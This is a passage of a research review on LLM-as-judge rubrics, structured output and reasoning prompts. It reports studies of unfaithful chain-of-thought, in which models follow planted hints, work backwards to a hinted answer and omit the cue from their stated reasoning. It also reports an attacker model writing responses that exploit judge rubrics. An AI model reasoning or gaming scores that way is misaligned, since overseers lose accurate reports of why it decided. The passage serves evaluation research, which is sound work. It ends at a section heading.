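Lawyers call the separate conditions in a legal rule its elements. Servantez, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Logic*, used three rules from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. One of them, personal jurisdiction, determines whether a court may hear a case against a particular defendant. It has three elements:

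- A: the defendant is domiciled in the state.
- B: the defendant has sufficient contacts with the state, such as doing business there.
- C: the claim arises out of those contacts.

Under one rule, the court has jurisdiction if A or (B and C) is true. A chain-of-logic prompt shows the model one worked example with a different rule. The model then has to split the new rule into elements, write the logical expression that connects them, turn each element into a question and answer it with a reason. Finally, it evaluates the expression using the answers. This is rubric-guided reasoning in which the model writes both the rubric and the aggregation rule from the text of the law.

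In one case, GPT-3.5 had to decide whether an Oregon court could hear a claim over a car crash in Oregon. The defendant, Dustin, lived in Arizona and repaired computers in several states, including Oregon. With chain of logic, the model marked A false and B and C true, which made the expression true. With free-form reasoning, it accepted that Dustin had contacts with Oregon but answered false because it decided that the crash had nothing to do with his repair business. Both answers combine the elements correctly, but they differ on C. With chain of logic, the model's only reason for marking C true was that the crash happened in Oregon. The logical expression makes the disagreement easy to find but doesn't show which answer is right.

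Servantez and colleagues compared seven prompts on four models. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the prompts, averaged with equal weight for each of the three rules.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B | Mistral 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only, no example | 76.3 | 90.4 | 74.2 | 60.8 | 75.4 |
| Question plus the words "issue, rule, application, conclusion" | 57.2 | 90.6 | 65.3 | 62.8 | 69.0 |
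| One example, answer only | 72.6 | 88.6 | 65.1 | 45.5 | 68.0 |
| One example, free-form reasoning | 70.1 | 89.1 | 71.8 | 46.4 | 69.4 |
| One example, follow-up questions ("self-ask") | 68.2 | 86.3 | 67.5 | 46.5 | 67.1 |
| One example, chain of logic | 87.0 | 92.3 | 74.6 | 63.1 | 79.3 |

Chain of logic beat free-form reasoning on all four models, by 9.9 points on average. The gain was about 17 points on GPT-3.5 and Mistral and about 3 on GPT-4 and Llama. But the free-form prompt was a weak baseline. Its example applied a different rule, which seems to have hurt accuracy, since adding such an example with only its answer lowered the average from 75.4 to 68.0. Servantez and colleagues did not test a "think step by step" prompt without an example, which might have scored higher.

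Chain of logic scored 3.9 points higher on average than the question alone, with most of the gain coming from GPT-3.5. Llama gained 0.4 points. The personal jurisdiction task has only 50 cases, so one changed answer there moves a model's average by 0.67 points, more than Llama's entire gain.

The other prompts help show which part of the procedure mattered. Law students learn the standard outline "issue, rule, application, conclusion." Naming it in the prompt without explaining it lowered GPT-3.5's score by 19 points, so a list of generic stages is a poor substitute for the elements of the rule. Self-ask breaks the problem into questions, but it did worse than free-form reasoning. In the Oregon case, its questions were about whether the state had "specific" or "general" jurisdiction, which mostly restated the issue, while chain of logic tied its questions to the wording of the rule.

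Some of the gain came from arithmetic. One rule requires a claim of more than $75,000, and chain of logic's advantage with GPT-3.5 was especially large on the versions where the model had to do sums to check this. A calculator would do those sums more reliably.

In *Structured Evaluation of Legal Reasoning in LLMs*, a June 2025 workshop paper, Yu, Huang and Shao tried guided questions on Taiwanese family and inheritance law. They split six exam essays into 68 smaller questions and tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 3. All four did better with guidance. Gemini's accuracy rose from 83.2% to 94.5%, while ChatGPT's rose 2.4 points from 84.2%.

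These gains don't measure the value of prescribed steps, because a person confirmed or corrected every answer before the model moved on. In one question, a husband forges his parents' signatures as witnesses to his divorce, remarries and dies. Without guidance, Gemini assumed the divorce was valid, and its whole answer about who inherits followed from that mistake. An evaluator who corrects the first step removes the mistake whether or not the prescribed steps would have prevented it. The baseline prompt was also a plain request for an answer, without an instruction to reason freely. Yu and colleagues are inconsistent about which models they tested, since one passage gives results for GPT-4, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 instead. The study makes a reasonable case for checking a model's work at each step, which is a different intervention from giving it a checklist.

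### Medicine and the cost of a fixed format

Prescribed questions often come with a prescribed format, such as the JSON used in ARQs. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the format alone does harm by comparing ordinary prose with JSON and similar formats on five models. Their JSON had only two fields, one for the reasoning and one for the answer, so it didn't restrict the content of the reasoning.

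In DDXPlus, one of the tasks Tam and colleagues used, the model reads a patient profile and picks the most likely of 49 diseases. Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better in JSON mode, which makes the model produce valid JSON. The researchers suggest that the format helped by narrowing the possible answers. No version of the prompt told the model which symptoms to check or which guideline to follow, so the result shows only that the format helped one model, not whether a clinical checklist would beat free reasoning in diagnosis or triage.

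Asking for answers in JSON often lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks. On the GSM8K math problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 76.0% in prose to 49.3% when the prompt specified the JSON fields, and Llama 3 8B's fell from 75.1% to 48.9%. Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at about 89%. GPT-3.5 scored 74.7% when the prompt asked for JSON but left the fields open, so most of its drop occurred only when the fields were specified.

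The order of the fields explains part of the damage. In the Last Letter task, the model has to join the last letters of four names. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 always put the answer before the reasoning, so it was answering directly and explaining afterwards instead of using chain-of-thought. A rubric in JSON can cause the same problem if the verdict comes before the criteria.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt replied for .txt, a company that makes software for structured output, that the prompts for prose and JSON differed in more than format. One of the JSON prompts told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. With rewritten prompts, Llama 3 8B did slightly better with enforced structure on all three reasoning tasks. It scored 78% with enforced structure and 77% without it on GSM8K, 77% and 73% on Last Letter, and 44% and 41% on a task about tracking shuffled objects.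 The company has an interest in this result, but the criticism of the prompts is valid regardless. A blog post, *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), calls the rebuttal very compelling but still defends the claim in its own title.

Later work separates two things the original dispute mixed together, requesting a format in the prompt and enforcing it with software. The software blocks every token that would break the format, a method called *constrained decoding*. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested the request with and without enforcement. On six models with downloadable weights, the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, compared with 1.6 points for enforcement. Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, gained 1.2 to 2.5 points on average from the request.

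Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, explain why enforcement should be harmless once the reasoning is complete. Suppose a model has finished reasoning about a benefits claim. It gives "eligible" a probability of 0.6, "not eligible" 0.3 and an unusable reply such as "it depends" 0.1. If the software blocks the unusable reply, the remaining probabilities grow in proportion:

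P(eligible) = 0.6 / 0.9 ≈ 0.67 and P(not eligible) = 0.3 / 0.9 ≈ 0.33

Whichever verdict is correct, its probability has gone up. In general, the probability of the correct answer becomes p / Z, where p is its original probability and Z is how much probability the constraint allows along the path to that answer. Because Z can't exceed 1, the constraint never lowers the correct answer's probability unless it excludes that answer. For example, if the policy calls for "more information needed" and the form has no such option, the model can't give the right verdict.

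Experiments on small and medium open models, up to 27 billion parameters, were consistent with the argument. With the same prompt and output format, enforcing the format worked as well as or better than leaving it unenforced. The most consistent gains came from ruling out impossible answers, such as any reply to Last Letter that isn't exactly four letters long. The proof does not cover constraints on the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues tested one such constraint, forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step". This usually helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on competition math by 6.6 points.

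### The same steps in prose and in JSON

None of these comparisons separates the effect of a fixed format from the effect of a fixed set of steps. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, separated the two using 100 hard competition problems. One prompt asked the model to think step by step. A longer prompt told it to describe the problem, list the known values, choose an approach, and solve and verify each step in ordinary prose. The JSON prompt asked for the same content in labelled fields. The table gives accuracy in percent.

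| Model | Free-form | Prescribed steps in prose | Prescribed steps in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Neither the steps nor the format made a difference for Sonnet. The other two models lost about 8 points with the steps in prose and another 19 to 28 when they had to put them into JSON. Much of Haiku's loss in JSON came from answers that were cut off at the length limit. Lee and colleagues found no loss for the same model on their mix of math, science and logic problems, so the loss doesn't come from the model alone. Even with enough room to finish every answer, GPT-4o mini scored 28 points lower than with free-form reasoning.

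Fan attributes the loss of accuracy in the prose version to the longer prompt, but that prompt also prescribes the steps, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The steps themselves may have reduced accuracy. An instruction to list the known values adds no information for a model that can already solve the equation, whereas the elements of a legal rule or the pizzeria's guidelines contain information that the right answer depends on. This could explain why prescribed steps reduced accuracy in Fan's experiment but helped in those by Karov and colleagues and Servantez and colleagues, although differences in models and prompts could explain it too.

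Reasoning first and formatting later avoided most of the drop in score. When Haiku solved the problem in prose and then converted its solution to JSON, it scored 82.0%, compared with 54.3% when it did both at once in the same batch of tests. *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover* (2025) similarly found that when models wrote a plan for each problem before solving it, plans in natural language clearly outperformed plans in JSON. A designer could therefore keep the questions of an ARQ form, have the model answer them in prose and convert the result afterwards. Karov and colleagues did not report such a version, so their 4.1-point lead could understate how much the questions help.

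### When free reasoning loses the instructions

Free-form reasoning can lead a model to neglect part of a request. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured this with IFEval, a test of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer lowered the scores of 13 of 14 models. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%. On ComplexBench, where instructions depend on each other, every model did worse when asked to reason first.

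In the cases that changed, Li and colleagues found that models that reasoned first often focused on the content and missed a simple limit, or added a helpful explanation that broke a rule. They also found that after reasoning, the models gave less attention weight to the words of the instructions while writing the answer. This fits the rationale for ARQs but supports it only indirectly, because attention weights don't show that the model would have followed the instructions if it had given them more weight.

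A follow-up, *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026), suggests that the effect of thinking depends on the kind of instruction. It switched the thinking mode of five Qwen3 models on and off with the prompts unchanged. Thinking lowered the share of prompts with every instruction satisfied by only 0.6 to 3.5 points, but between 10% and 20% of the prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse. Compliance rose by 5.3 points for instructions that require planning, such as counting or coordinating parts of the response, but fell by 8.5 points for instructions about exact form, where one stray comma means failure.

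Senthil Kumar sorted the instructions into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so a split in those results is unsurprising. Four Hunyuan models provide better evidence because the groups were already fixed when he applied them to those models. With thinking, their scores rose by 11 to 20 points on planning and fell by 5 to 10 on exact form, while their overall scores stayed level or rose. Longer answers explain a good part of the loss on exact form, which shrank to about 2 points among Qwen3 answers of similar length with and without thinking.

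Applying a policy is more like following the planning instructions than the ban on commas, because the model has to track several conditions and reach an outcome consistent with all of them. Free reasoning may well therefore help, as it did in Karov and colleagues' guideline tests. But mentioning a rule in the reasoning did not guarantee that the model followed it. For planning instructions, how closely the most relevant passage of the trace matched the instruction had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with whether the final answer complied.

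Reasoning models can be especially hard to instruct. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, added one to three checkable instructions to math problems and tested 23 such models. The best, Qwen3-14B, followed all the instructions on 50.7% of the prompts, and compliance fell as the reasoning got longer. Adding the instructions also lowered Qwen3-14B's math accuracy from 71.4% to 64.3%. All 23 were open models from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to current commercial systems.

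Those instructions concerned the final response, but a rubric-guided prompt is meant to control the reasoning before it. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested whether open reasoning models, including GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, follow instructions about the language, format and length of their reasoning. Even for the best model, fewer than 25% of the reasoning traces complied, and compliance fell as tasks got harder. The benchmark did not include lists of criteria, which models may follow more readily. If they don't, a model may reach its verdict without the checklist and only fill it in afterward, in the visible answer.

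## Experiments that change the rubric itself

A judge can follow its rubric exactly and still give the wrong verdict, because the rubric may reward the wrong thing. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop that accepts returned electronics for 30 days and a chatbot that fluently tells a customer the limit is 60 days. A judge whose rubric rewards "helpful, factual, and clear" answers may score this one highly, since the rubric doesn't mention checking answers against the shop's policy. Experiments that keep the judge fixed and vary the rubric show how much damage a poor rubric does and what makes rubrics better.

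### Testing a rubric like a measuring instrument

Roy and colleagues, who work at Amazon, study general rubrics that apply to many different requests. They treat the judge and its rubric together as a measuring instrument. The same model with two rubrics is two instruments, and each needs its own checks. They run four:

- **Structure:** whether each criterion tests a single behaviour, doesn't contradict itself, has a clear scope and gives the judge something concrete to look for in the response. Three models vote on five such properties.
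- **Reliability:** whether different judges give similar scores, whether one judge repeats its verdicts, and whether scores survive a rewording of the criterion.
- **Preference fit:** whether the rubric helps a judge predict which of two responses people preferred.
- **Resistance to exploitation:** how often a bad response can get a high score.

The researchers applied these checks to rubrics from six sources, using four datasets of response pairs that people had compared. AgentEval generates criteria from a task description. Auto-Rubric, AutoRule, CritiQ, Inverse CAI and PReMISE, the researchers' own method, extract criteria from people's choices.

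| Source of the rubric | Structure (out of 5) | Agreement between judges (alpha) | Verdicts that change on a rerun | Successful exploits | Preferences predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.582 | 28.1% | 33.0% | 68.2% |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.319 | 13.9% | 29.7% | 68.7% |
| AutoRule | 2.12 | 0.513 | 25.9% | 50.2% | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 4.40 | 0.358 | 34.6% | 43.9% | 68.1% |
| Inverse CAI | 3.44 | 0.558 | 37.8% | 51.7% | 67.5% |
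| PReMISE, before repairs | 4.21 | 0.531 | 26.3% | 46.4% | 65.0% |

No source comes first on every measure. Auto-Rubric leads the last three columns but has the lowest agreement between judges. Its criteria are also very narrow. In the one collection where Roy and colleagues counted, the average criterion applied to only 3% of requests.

Agreement between judges was weak evidence that a rubric is safe to use. On a collection of conversations about helpfulness and harm, judges using the Inverse CAI rubric agreed closely (alpha = 0.805), yet 68.7% of attempts to exploit the rubric succeeded.

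The rubrics also did little to help judges predict people's preferences. Roy and colleagues improved their PReMISE rubric by dropping criteria that didn't reliably favour the preferred response, such as ones about length. This raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%, averaged over three judges and two prompts. But with the prompt that asked for a single overall verdict, the improved rubric only brought the judges back to about the accuracy they had with no rubric. The three judges averaged 68.2% with no rubric, 65.6% with the original rubric and 68.3% with the improved one.

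### Exploiting the wording of a criterion

Roy and colleagues call their measure of exploitation the *Verified Fool Rate*. An attacking model, Kimi K2 Thinking, is given a criterion and writes 500 responses intended to score highly while violating the criterion's purpose. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, scores each response from 0 to 10. If a response scores 7 or more, a third model, which isn't shown the score, classifies it as a genuine success or an exploit.

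Verified Fool Rate = (exploits that score at least 7) / (all attacks)

A rate of 46.4% means that about 232 attacks in 500 succeed. To lower it, a model reads examples of the judge's mistakes and edits the criterion. It can choose from seven kinds of edit, such as capping the score when an answer has a fatal flaw, splitting a criterion in two, or naming something that should earn no credit. The researchers keep an edit only if it lowers the Verified Fool Rate without making the scores less reliable on a development set. Here is one of their edits, paraphrased:

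| Before | After |
|---|---|
| The answer gives complete, working code for the user's request. Score it from 1 to 5 for completeness and correctness. | Give 0 if the user did not ask for code or a change to code. Otherwise, score the code from 1 to 5 for correctness and completeness. Give no credit for standard imports or placeholder comments that do nothing. |

The new last sentence keeps an answer full of stubs from passing as complete. The first sentence needs some care because it gives a zero on every request unrelated to code. That zero is harmless when the judge compares two answers to the same request, but it would lower a total score unless the aggregation rule skips the criterion.

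Repairs like this one lowered the average Verified Fool Rate from 46.4% to 36.0% (about 180 successful attacks in 500), while alpha fell only slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519. When Roy and colleagues minimised exploitation without considering reliability, the rate fell to 29.9%, but alpha dropped to 0.488 and verdicts changed more often on a rerun. The less exploitable rubrics predicted preferences no better, with about 65% accuracy.

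These rates depend on how accurately the model identifies exploits. Three people checked 42 high-scoring responses, and a majority of them agreed with 16 of the 22 exploits the model had flagged. They also found three it had missed. The true rates are therefore probably somewhat lower, but the drop after the repairs should be real if the model makes similar errors before and after them.

Precise criteria can be easier to exploit than vague ones. For example, one PReMISE criterion requires a response to base its claims on evidence, and an attacker can imitate this by adding citations and technical vocabulary that don't support the claims. A criterion like "helpful" gives an attacker nothing as specific to imitate, which may be why AgentEval's broad criteria had a lower Verified Fool Rate. "Helpful" still isn't a better criterion, because it is much harder to tell when a response has violated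 it.

### Judging criteria together or separately

A judge's verdict on one criterion should not depend on which other criteria are in the prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tests whether it does, using three Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B. It compares verdicts when each criterion gets a separate call with verdicts when the whole list is in one prompt, compares shorter lists with longer ones, changes the order of the criteria, and adds irrelevant criteria from other conversations. The response being judged stays the same in every comparison.

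On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of the criteria, but all the verdicts matched in only 36% of the conversations. The second figure is much lower because a single changed verdict breaks the match. If ten verdicts each had an independent 88.7% chance of staying the same, all ten would do so about 30% of the time. Random variation explains little of the disagreement, since the models gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when they repeated the same evaluation.

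Scoring criteria together in one call changed the scores more when there were more criteria. On science questions scored from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B's scores in a joint call differed from its separate scores by an average of 0.20 points with two criteria and 0.36 with eight.

In one example, Qwen3-14B judged a fill-in-the-blank answer about business ethics that cited no source. It gave the answer 3 out of 5 when judging factuality alone, because the idea was accurate but unsupported. When it also judged comprehension and readability in the same call, it lowered the factuality score to 2 and wrote that the answer had no factual evidence at all. The comprehension score rose from 3 to 4, so adding the scores together would cancel out the two changes.

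The study also trained the models to judge a whole list of criteria at once and reach the same verdicts as when they judged each criterion separately. For Qwen3-8B, the share of science answers on which every score matched rose from 22% to 59%. Qwen3-32B did not improve on HealthBench.

The study's own results cast doubt on this training's assumption that separate verdicts are better. Before training, Qwen3-8B's verdicts on HealthBench agreed with GPT-4.1, the reference, more often in joint calls (77.3%) than in separate ones (72.9%). After training, its joint verdicts agreed only 73.1% of the time. For Qwen3-32B, separate calls were slightly better, at 83.0% against 81.5%. Related criteria can give a judge useful context, so a verdict that changes when criteria are judged together isn't always a mistake.

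Comparing judges with human labels provides a firmer test. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,458 human labels in a benchmark called RuVerBench. Each label records whether a long piece of AI work meets one criterion. The work is either a research report, averaging about 7,100 tokens, or the full record of a coding agent's actions, averaging about 49,400. The main score is balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on criteria the work meets and its accuracy on criteria the work fails, so guessing scores 50.

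When 18 models judged one criterion per call, the best came close to the human annotators. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7 on research reports and GPT-5.4 scored 89.4 on coding. The two groups of annotators averaged 94.5 and 90.5 against the final labels, which came from reconciling their own answers.

Peng and colleagues then tested six models on a fifth of the data, with several criteria in each call. The table shows the change in score for the five models with complete results on both tasks.

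| Judge | Reports, 2 criteria | Reports, 4 criteria | Coding, 2 criteria | Coding, 4 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −1.7 | −1.1 | −20.0 | −31.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.6 | −1.9 | −8.9 | −26.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | +0.3 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −23.0 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1.9 | −15.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −3.7 | −1.5 | −9.5 | −15.4 |

Batching did little harm on reports but a great deal on coding, probably because the evidence in a coding record is scattered over many commands, edits and failed attempts, and the judge has to search the record again for each criterion. The coding figures are rough because only about 29 of the roughly 170 coding labels in the sample would be failures, so one changed verdict on a failed criterion can move the score by nearly two points. Noise of that size may explain why GPT-OSS-120B gained 6.6 points with three criteria, but it can't explain why all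 five models lost 15 to 31 points with four.

Separate calls use more input tokens because the judge has to read the case again for each criterion. An average coding record with five criteria takes about 247,000 input tokens instead of 49,400. For a short answer like the silicon one, the increase is trivial. Dev and colleagues found that one prompt with the whole rubric worked best, but this finding came partly from essays, which are much shorter than coding records, so it doesn't conflict with Peng and colleagues' results. A reasonable policy is to batch criteria on short cases, after checking a sample against separate calls, and to use separate calls on long ones.

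Even separate calls don't guarantee that the judge applies the criterion it was given. In one RuVerBench case, a user asked a coding assistant for a secret key. The assistant refused but cited a hidden rule from its instructions, which broke the criterion that it should not reveal those instructions. The judge marked the criterion as met because the assistant had protected the key.

### Rubrics written by models

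Writing a rubric for every task takes expert time, so many systems have the model write its own. A model-written rubric can be worse than no rubric. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested two judges on JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs in subjects such as math and coding, and on PPE, a collection of human preferences between chatbot responses. The table gives the judges' accuracy in percent.

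| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama-3.1-405B, JudgeBench | Llama-3.1-405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the request alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written after seeing sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Refined recursively | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Rubrics written from the request alone lowered the judges' accuracy by 10 to 16 points. On JudgeBench, both judges fell below the 50% expected from guessing. Ties may partly explain this. The judge adds up yes-or-no verdicts and prefers the response with the higher total, so two responses that both meet a set of broad criteria tie, and a tie can't match the right choice.

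Shen and colleagues' method, *recursive refinement*, is designed to find criteria that distinguish between responses. A model reads eight sample responses and proposes a rubric. If more than two samples meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. The method then discards criteria that overlap with others or that favour a weak model's response over a strong model's. It repeats these steps until it has rejected 15 proposals. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

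Their mathematical argument explains why overlap matters. Suppose each criterion casts a vote for one of two responses, and is right somewhat more often than not. Let w be the weights of the criteria, μ the average strength of their votes for the better response, and Σ the covariance of their errors, which measures how far they go wrong together. Then, in simplified form:

P(wrong verdict) ≤ exp(−½ (w·μ)² / (wᵀΣw))

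A larger fraction lowers the limit on errors. If m criteria are equally good and equally weighted, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the fraction is proportional to m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). Twenty criteria count as 20 if their errors are independent, but as only 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9, if the correlation is 0.5. A long rubric can therefore contain only about as much information as two equally good criteria with independent errors.

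The final step therefore reduces the weight of criteria whose verdicts are correlated. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 70.0% with equal weights to 73.3%.

### Learning criteria from close calls

*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares model-written rubrics with human ones on RubricBench, which contains 1,147 pairs of responses that are hard to tell apart. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, accuracy was 55.2% with no rubric, 59.0% with rubrics the model wrote itself and 83.1% with human rubrics. The judge could evidently apply good criteria but was bad at writing them.

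Sun and colleagues argue that models write criteria describing what a good answer looks like, such as clarity and completeness, which both candidates usually meet. Their method instead bases criteria on what separates the answer people preferred from the one they rejected. From about 36,600 such pairs, it builds a bank of roughly 1,000 criteria and learns a weight for each. Over three rounds, it finds pairs that the current criteria get wrong or barely get right, creates more near misses, and adds criteria that distinguish them. The method is named after support vector machines, an older kind of classifier whose decision boundary depends on the cases closest to it. For each new request, the method picks six criteria from the bank without seeing the responses.

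With these criteria, GPT-OSS-120B reached 82.8%, 0.3 points below its result with human rubrics. The same bank also worked for four other judges, and accuracy across all five averaged 80.6%, compared with 57.4% without a rubric and 57.3% with rubrics the judges wrote themselves.

The learned and human rubrics had similar accuracy but led to different outcomes on 26.8% of the pairs, and each was correct on about half of those. In one case, a user asked for a polished version of a personal statement. The learned criteria favoured a neat list of suggestions, whereas the human rubric required a revision.

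Results outside RubricBench are less impressive. On three broader benchmarks, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.2% with the learned rubrics, 87.0% with no rubrics and 78.5% with its own rubrics. On the safety portion of RewardBench, one of the three benchmarks, the learned rubrics lowered the model's accuracy from 91.4% to 82.8%. Sun and colleagues' data came from general, coding, multilingual and science requests, which may have contained too few examples of when a model should refuse.

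Sun and colleagues also reran recursive refinement on RubricBench, where it scored only 57.6%. This suggests that the gains Shen and colleagues reported may not carry over easily, but it doesn't refute them, since the two groups used different judges and benchmarks.

### Which design features have support

The best-supported rubric feature is the use of criteria that separate good answers from nearly good ones. When Sun and colleagues asked instead for criteria that describe a good response, accuracy on RubricBench fell by 9.3 points. Giving the six chosen criteria equal weight had a larger effect, cutting accuracy from 82.8% to 64.3%. In Shen and colleagues' test, the loss was only 3.3 points. Equal weights therefore need testing, even though they look neutral.

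Huynh, Gomez and colleagues (2026) also found support for separate calls in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, their study of essay scoring and instruction following. Separate calls, representative examples and added context tended to increase judges' agreement with human graders, while more complex rubrics reduced it.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying the wording of rubrics without using human labels made judges agree more with each other but did not make them agree more with people. A clarification can lead every judge to resolve an ambiguity in the same wrong way. Removing the criteria on which judges disagree may work better. CalibratedRubric, a method that *Agreement Without Alignment* cites, does this and raised agreement with human labels.

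Telling the judge to be strict isn't a dependable fix either. In Peng and colleagues' coding tests, a strict prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Majority voting over repeated verdicts usually raised scores by a few points, mostly from the first three to five votes. But GPT-OSS-120B lost 3.6 points with nine votes, because it was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the criteria, and voting made errors on those criteria more likely.

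Most of this evidence concerns rubrics meant to predict what people prefer. Roy and colleagues explicitly exclude safety limits and other hard rules that should override preferences. An exam board can't drop a criterion because readers like answers that fail it, and a benefits office can't base its weights on popular opinion. Both can still test their criteria before using them by trying to find bad answers that meet them, and add exclusions to rule those answers out.

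## Experiments that plant a misleading cue

Adding a note that another grader gave the silicon answer full marks might raise the model's score for that answer from 5 to 7. The note would then have changed the decision, and a reader can check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. If the reasoning instead justifies the two extra points with the student's "clear grasp of core charge", it leaves out the real cause.

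Researchers run each case with and without the cue. They measure how often the decision moves towards the cue and, when it does, how often the reasoning acknowledges the cue. A low rate of acknowledgement means the reasoning often omits something that affected the decision. It doesn't show whether the steps the model wrote influenced the decision. Researchers test that by editing the reasoning.

### Hints on exam questions

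The design goes back to Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions after a few worked examples, and reordered the options so that the correct answer in every example had the same letter. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, the models often picked that letter on the new question too, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The free-form reasoning never mentioned the pattern. When the pattern pointed to a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed arguments for that answer.

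Two years later, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models by putting a suggested answer in the prompt. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They also describe a case in which a model was given a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer is 4. It wrote what looked like a normal derivation, with an intermediate value of 0.8, but an analysis of its internal computation indicated that it had worked backwards from 4 to get the 0.8. A grader would be doing the same thing if it settled on a score of 7 and then marked criterion C true to reach it.

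### What counts as acknowledging a hint

The percentages depend heavily on who or what reads the reasoning. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 reasoning traces from 12 open-weight models. In each one, the model had switched to a wrong answer that a hint suggested. Three classifiers then decided whether the trace acknowledged the hint:

- A set of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found acknowledgement in 74.4% of traces.
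- The same patterns, with a panel of three language models voting on the traces that matched none of them, gave 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%.

The gap was widest when the hint was someone's opinion, such as a professor's. The patterns and panel classified 97.3% of those traces as acknowledging the hint, while Claude classified 53.9% that way, and kappa between the two was only 0.06. Many of the disputed traces include the professor's suggestion of B but then present B as the result of independent analysis. Young considers both readings defensible, but Claude's seems more useful to an auditor. The model had switched to the professor's answer, so the claim of independent analysis is probably misleading, and a reader who believed it would conclude that the professor made no difference.

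The choice of classifier also changes the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 with the patterns and panel but seventh with Claude. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% and 74.8% with the two classifiers, compared with the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported using different prompts and another version of the model. No human labels are available to check which classifier is right. The early figures are therefore good evidence that models often omit hints, but they don't reliably measure how often.

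Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false, because a short explanation can't list everything that influenced an answer. To test this, they sampled many explanations for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations from a small Gemma model mentioned it was close to 90%. For two other small models, it stayed below 50%. Extra samples hardly raised the chance of a mention when hints were hidden in metadata or visual marks.

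The 90% figure offers little reassurance to a student who appeals a grade, because the student usually gets one explanation rather than 16. If each explanation had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would produce at least one mention about 89% of the time.

A reader who sees only a model's answer may miss signs of a hint that appear in its thinking. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young examined 10,506 cases in which reasoning models followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, the thinking before the answer contained words related to the hint, but the visible answer did not. A rubric that a model fills in as part of its visible answer could also omit these signs.

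Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, gave 15 open-weight models clues about a user's preferences, such as political views. Every model was less likely to write that it was tailoring its answer when the clue came from a software tool than when the same text was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Asking the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the difference in only seven of the 15. This is a problem for agents that look up information. A benefits assistant, for example, would receive many irrelevant details through a tool when it retrieves an applicant's file.

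### Labels on the texts being judged

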